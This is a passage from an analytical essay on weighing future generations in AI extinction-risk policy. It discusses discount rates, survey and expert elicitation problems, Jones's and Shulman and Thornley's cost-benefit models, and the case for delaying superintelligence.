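Here *growth* is how fast people will become richer, and η (eta) is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as they do. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. Economists have expertise about growth, and they can study η partly by looking at how people treat risk and inequality. The experts disagreed about pure time preference, which is the part that concerns the worth of future people as such. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

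Agreement on the total can hide this disagreement, as two invented economists show:

| | Economist A | Economist B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0% | 1.2% |
| η | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Growth | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Discount rate | 2% | 2% |

Because they agree on 2%, Economists A and B would give the same advice about an investment that pays money in 100 years. But they would disagree about how much to count lives saved in 100 years. Assuming neither thinks a death matters less when the victim is rich, A counts each of those lives fully, and B counts each as e^(−1.2), or about 0.3, of a life today.

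Real experts reach their rates in even more varied ways. Drupp and his colleagues found that most of them didn't follow the simple formula. Putting the experts' average answers into it gives a rate of about 3.4%, while the average rate they recommended was about 2.3%. Some experts start from market interest rates, some from ethics, and many from a mixture. Frikk Nesje, Drupp and two others later put similar questions to philosophers, and reported in 2023 that philosophers and economists agreed on the path climate policy should take, but for different reasons. This agreement is useful for climate policy but much less so for AI policy, because reasons that lead to the same emissions target may lead to very different views about extinction.

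The discount rate may also have an extinction forecast built into it. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, set its rate of pure time preference at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity would no longer exist. Over a century, that amounts to an almost 10% chance of extinction. Under the definition used here, the 0.1% is a discount for uncertainty rather than pure time preference. An analyst who uses such a rate to judge a policy for preventing extinction also has to lower the rate, since the policy would make extinction less likely.

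An analyst cannot remove moral disagreement among experts by averaging their answers, because the result depends on what is averaged. Suppose half of the experts choose a pure time preference of zero and half choose 2.2% a year. The mean rate is 1.1%, which gives a life in 500 years a weight of 0.004. Averaging the weights that the experts would each give that life produces 0.5, over a hundred times as much, because half of them count it fully.

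### Whether philosophers' judgements are steadier

Moral philosophers spend years on questions such as whether it matters that possible people never exist, so we might expect their answers to depend less on how a researcher asks. In a 2012 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this by giving moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities.

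In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, somebody can save them by pushing a man into its path, and in the other by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it did everybody else.

The order of the cases also affected the general principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. So a philosopher's principle can fit her judgements perfectly, but both may depend partly on which case she read first. Similarly, the students consistently priced longer noises higher, but their prices started from an arbitrary figure.

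In a 2015 paper, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect by having some participants pause and think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't help. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very issues, or that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected by the order. They were also as susceptible as other academics to a change of wording, in which a programme that would save 200 of 600 people was instead described as one in which 400 would die.

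These experiments are good evidence that philosophical training doesn't make moral judgements steady in general, but they don't show that philosophers lack steady views about future generations. Someone who has defended a position on population ethics in print for twenty years will probably still defend it next month, whichever case she reads first. In the study by Schubert and colleagues, people devoted to reducing extinction risk also gave much the same answers with and without a prompt. But people who already think extinction is uniquely bad are more likely to choose that work, so expertise may not have produced their steadiness.

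It is harder to tell whether experts' moral judgements are better, because we have nothing like the tournament's 38 resolved questions to check them against. A philosopher has some advantages that we can check without agreeing with her conclusions. She is more likely to notice when a question leaves open which future people it is about. She will also know what the person-affecting and impersonal views imply, for instance that counting every possible life equally can justify enormous sacrifices today. These are matters of logic, and others can follow the arguments once someone explains them.

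A philosopher's argument is more useful to a legislator than the philosopher's vote. If 60% of philosophers thought that preventing future lives was a serious loss, that figure alone would give an unconvinced citizen little reason to change her mind, since the other 40% know the same arguments. An explanation of what her own view implies might give her a stronger reason.

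## What public preferences can justify when the people affected are unborn

If philosophers' votes can't settle how much future people matter, a legislator may prefer to count the votes of citizens, who have to live under the laws and pay for them. Suppose a poll finds that 60% of citizens want governments to delay the most advanced AI by ten years for the sake of people born after 2100. What this result can justify depends on how the legislator uses it.

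### Three uses of a survey result

The legislator might treat the poll as a *democratic mandate*, reasoning that she should vote for the delay because the public wants it. For this purpose, a majority should still favour the delay under any fair wording, after hearing its drawbacks, and when the law takes effect, though it doesn't matter much if some individuals change their minds. The example of the coin-tossing town shows that a steady average isn't enough. Poll respondents, unlike voters in a referendum, also know that they aren't deciding anything, so a poll is at best a forecast of the mandate that a vote would give.

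She might instead use the poll to measure *present people's welfare*, meaning how much better off the delay would make living citizens, including those who would be glad to have protected their descendants. A cost-benefit analyst needs an amount for this. It should stay about the same whichever elicitation method or anchor the researcher uses, and it should rise with the size of the benefit. Even a completely firm majority may not reveal such an amount. Under this use, the interests of the unborn count only to the extent that living people care about them.

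Or she might take the answers as *evidence about what is right*. Answers that are good evidence should change when people learn relevant facts or hear good arguments, but not when a researcher reorders the questions. Stability over time is weak evidence by itself that the answers are right, since many societies approved of slavery for centuries.

Surveying more people helps only if respondents are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose there is a right answer, and each of 10,001 people independently has a 51% chance of finding it. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a slight bias towards their own generation lowers that chance to 49%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Such a bias is quite likely when respondents would make the sacrifices and the people who would benefit can't answer.

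### Should policy follow the public's weighting?

The argument for giving future people whatever weight the public gives them goes roughly like this:

1. How much living people should give up for later generations is partly a question of value, which experts can't settle on everyone's behalf.
2. A democratic government should settle disputed questions of value according to its citizens' preferences.
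3. Citizens have preferences about how much later generations count.
4. Researchers can measure those preferences.
5. So a government should give later generations the weight that researchers find.

An obvious objection to relying on public preferences is that the unborn have no say in them. Revesz and Shahabian (2011), in *Climate Change and Future Generations*, cite Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit's remark that appealing to democracy gives no answer when the people affected have no vote.

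A democrat can rightly reply that living people have to decide for the unborn, since nobody can consult them and every large policy, including doing nothing, affects them. But this doesn't show that living people may give the unborn whatever weight they like. Somebody has to make decisions for a small child too, and we still expect her guardian to consider what he owes her.

The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. People who grow up under a tyranny that AI made permanent could fairly complain that nobody considered them. Extinction would leave nobody to complain, so the objection fails on a person-affecting view but not on an impersonal one.

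Majorities can be wrong about what they owe to others. If 80% of a country's voters want to dump toxic waste in a neighbour's river, their agreement doesn't make it acceptable. The democratic argument also doesn't help a citizen decide how to vote. If she wonders how much weight her great-grandchildren deserve, telling her that the government will follow her opinion doesn't answer her question.

Defenders of the argument can accept this, because a majority can be wrong without officials being entitled to overrule it. According to Revesz and Shahabian, the legal scholar Eric Posner accepts that treating generations equally may be ethically correct, but thinks it a mistake to expect this of voters or electoral politics. Officials can be wrong about ethics too, and voters can't easily remove a civil servant whose moral views they reject. On this view, people who want more weight given to the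 unborn should persuade their fellow citizens.

I find this reply convincing against officials who would quietly substitute their own weights, but less so against open legal limits on what a majority may do. Many democracies already have such limits to protect minorities, and a country could adopt similar ones to protect later generations.

The objection that people construct their preferences when asked is more damaging, because it challenges both whether citizens have the relevant preferences and whether researchers can measure them. If the number of future lives that people treat as equal to one present life changes several-fold depending on how the question is asked, a government that adopts that number is partly following whoever wrote the question.

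We accept election results even though voters also construct many of their preferences during campaigns. A vote has authority because opposing campaigns can challenge each other, everyone can see the question on the ballot, and the result has consequences. A telephone survey about saving lives in 2126 has none of these features.

The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. Most people firmly believe that later generations deserve some weight, so a government can reasonably claim that the public supports taking them into account, but not that the public has chosen a discount rate of 3.8%.

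### Discount rates from behaviour or from ethics

Economists similarly disagree about where discount rates should come from. In a 1996 report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Kenneth Arrow and colleagues distinguished two approaches. The *descriptive* approach infers the rate from the trade-offs people make between the present and the future, mainly by saving and investing. The *prescriptive* approach derives it from ethical principles.

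The choice matters a lot over long periods. The economist William Nordhaus, who favours the descriptive approach, set pure time preference at 1.5% a year. The Stern Review, which took the prescriptive approach, set it at 0.1%. A person's welfare 500 years from now has a weight of about 0.0006 at Nordhaus's rate and about 0.6 at Stern's.

Descriptive economists point out that people save far less than they would if they valued later generations equally. Under one simple model, in which a given percentage rise in income is equally valuable to rich and poor, the best share of income to save is

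(return on investment − pure time preference) / return on investment

With a 4% return and Stern's 0.1% rate of pure time preference, people should save 97.5% of their income, which nobody does. A more realistic saving rate of 22.5% would require a rate of pure time preference of about 3%.

But the model leaves out technological progress. The economist Bradford DeLong showed that if technology alone makes people 3% richer each year, the best saving rate falls to (4 − 0.1 − 3) / 4, or 22.5%, without any change in pure time preference. The world saved about 24% in 2007. Saving at that rate is therefore compatible with caring about later generations almost as much as our own.

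Revesz and Shahabian give further reasons to doubt that saving reveals much about concern for future generations. People save largely for their own old age. Spending on their children's education doesn't count as saving, though it is often their largest gift to the next generation. And someone who would join a collective effort to protect the future may see no point in acting alone, as with Hana's donation. Market rates also give the rich more influence than the poor. The economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn object to this, arguing that nobody would want voters' incomes to affect policy on the death penalty.

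A person can accept the democratic argument and still reject market rates. The economist Stephen Marglin did so in 1963. He thought that only the current generation's preferences should count, but that markets failed to reveal them.

Revesz and Shahabian put more trust in surveys about saving lives, and infer that people don't significantly discount the welfare of future generations. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because it comes partly from Cropper's surveys, in which people gave much less weight to lives saved in 100 years than to lives saved today.

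A better argument for using market rates doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about the future. If a fund would make the people of 2126 richer than a safety project of the same cost would, and they would prefer the money, we should set up the fund. This argument works for damage that money can repair, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to inherit the fund.

Even perfect evidence of how people treat the future wouldn't show how they ought to treat it. Descriptive economists can answer that governments should respect their citizens' choices, but that answer relies on the democratic argument and has the same difficulties.

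Philosophers who take the prescriptive approach also disagree with one another. Simon Caney argues that someone's date of birth doesn't make their needs less pressing or lower their moral status. *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (δ stands for pure time preference) replies that we can care more about some people without thinking that others have a lower moral status, as a man does when he cares most about his wife. Perhaps we may likewise favour our children over our grandchildren, and our grandchildren over more distant descendants.

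I doubt that caring less about more distant descendants justifies a steady discount on everyone born later. Suppose each of us gives a child half the weight we give ourselves, a grandchild a quarter, and so on. A child's two parents together give her a weight of one, and so do a grandchild's four grandparents. As long as family lines don't overlap, the total concern for each later person does not fall. A discount reappears only if we treat humanity as a single parent whose ties weaken with each generation, which is close to what the paper proposes for global decisions.

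Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, also argues that people give less weight to later generations more because they feel socially distant than because they live later. If so, a legislator who follows public discount rates is following the same preference that leads voters to care less about foreigners, and would have to defend favouring people who feel socially close.

### Jones's calculation for people alive now

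All of this matters less if protecting people alive today is already worth the cost. In a preliminary paper from January 2025, the economist Charles Jones examined whether it is.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value US agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's national income per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

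The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. Jones also built a model in which safety spending only partly works. Its main assumptions are:

- If nobody spends anything on safety, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth about 120 years of average consumption, after adjusting for ten years of ageing and a small discount.
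- Later generations count for nothing.

If a country spends a share s of its income on safety every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8%, which would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life reduces the best share to 8.3%. When he ran the model 10 million times with randomly varied inputs, the best share averaged 8.1%, though in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing. Giving some weight to later generations, as if they were equal in number to people alive now, raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

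These results are hard to reconcile with the assumptions. By Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.5% × 120, or 60% of one year's income. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's income and achieves only part of that reduction. The model seems to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

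Counting all ten years of cost and leaving everything else unchanged gives roughly these results:

| Risk without spending | Weight on later generations | Best share of income to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0% |
| 1% | Some, as in Jones's example | 5% |
| 5% | None | 8% |
| 10% | None | 16% |

On this recalculation, present lives alone can still justify very large spending if the risk is 5% or 10%, the median estimates AI researchers gave for extinction or severe disempowerment in 2023 and 2024. If the risk is 1%, present lives alone justify no spending, but adding even modest concern for later generations justifies spending 5% of income.

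The result also depends on how much risk the money removes, which is the assumption with the least evidence. In the model, spending the first 1% of a year's income removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. Early spending on a neglected problem could easily remove much more.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley are more optimistic about what early spending can achieve. They consider a package that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and fund measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

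They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the package would lower the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then use deliberately cautious figures:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
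3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package therefore passes the test even if we count no benefits to the unborn or to foreigners. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, the benefits to Americans are over 20 times the cost.

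The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In step 5, the package breaks even for living Americans at a reduction of about 0.08 points. Under Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, $400 billion would lower extinction risk from AI by only about 0.005 points. The comparison is rough, because Shulman and Thornley also include other risks and catastrophes that some people survive. They defend their figure by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of our world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible to me, but it isn't based on measurement. Their case is stronger for pandemics, because the damage from Covid-19 would justify their proposed spending even if nothing worse ever happened.

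Shulman and Thornley think *longtermists*, people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, should campaign for this kind of policy. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out.

They also think that such a government would achieve little extra safety, because the best measures would already have passed the ordinary test and later ones would add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease spreads and a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Suppose also that safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would cut it by only another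 quarter of a point.

On one view, governments should take account of the unborn through what citizens are willing to pay to protect them. Refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation would save few people alive today, so they would fail a test that counted only those lives. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more.

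Counting what people say they would pay to protect future generations is an appealing compromise because it treats their concern for the future as part of their own welfare and lets them decide how much it is worth. However, it relies on stated payments for a moral cause, so it has the same problem as the Atlanta bird survey. People might offer the same $5 for one refuge or a hundred.

### When the weight decides

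A government can decide on safety research or inspections that cost little relative to the lives they protect without knowing how much the public values the unborn, but it does need to know this for policies that heavily burden living people, the clearest example being a long delay to AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

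About 170,000 people die every day, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out, and advanced AI might be able to prevent many of those deaths. Suppose it could prevent all of them as soon as it arrived. A ten-year delay would then cost about 620 million lives. The formula from the pause example gives the fall in extinction risk that would justify the delay, if there are 8 billion people alive and ten trillion would live later:

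| Weight of a later person relative to a living one | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.4 |
| 1/100 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.006 |

The table overstates the harm of delay, since AI would not end all deaths overnight. It also treats every death alike, whereas *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts the years of life that people could gain. Still, the table shows when the weight given to unborn people affects the decision. Someone who expects the delay to cut the risk from 20% to 10% should favour it even if she gives them no weight. If she expects a cut from 2% to 1%, she should favour it only if she gives each unborn person at least about 1/185 of the weight of a living one.

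A legislator can't currently use surveys to determine whether the public's weight is above or below 1/185. Cropper's figure of 45 later lives doesn't help, because it concerns saving people who will exist, not ensuring that anyone will exist.

The choice also depends on how much good AI could do for those who survive. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who acts on behalf of humanity and compares extinction with enormous wealth. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If some risk remains, the planner may give up transformative AI altogether when extra wealth can improve people's lives only up to a limit, but may accept the risk when there is no limit. Two voters who give the unborn the same weight could therefore disagree about a permanent ban because only one thinks life could become thousands of times better than it is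 now.
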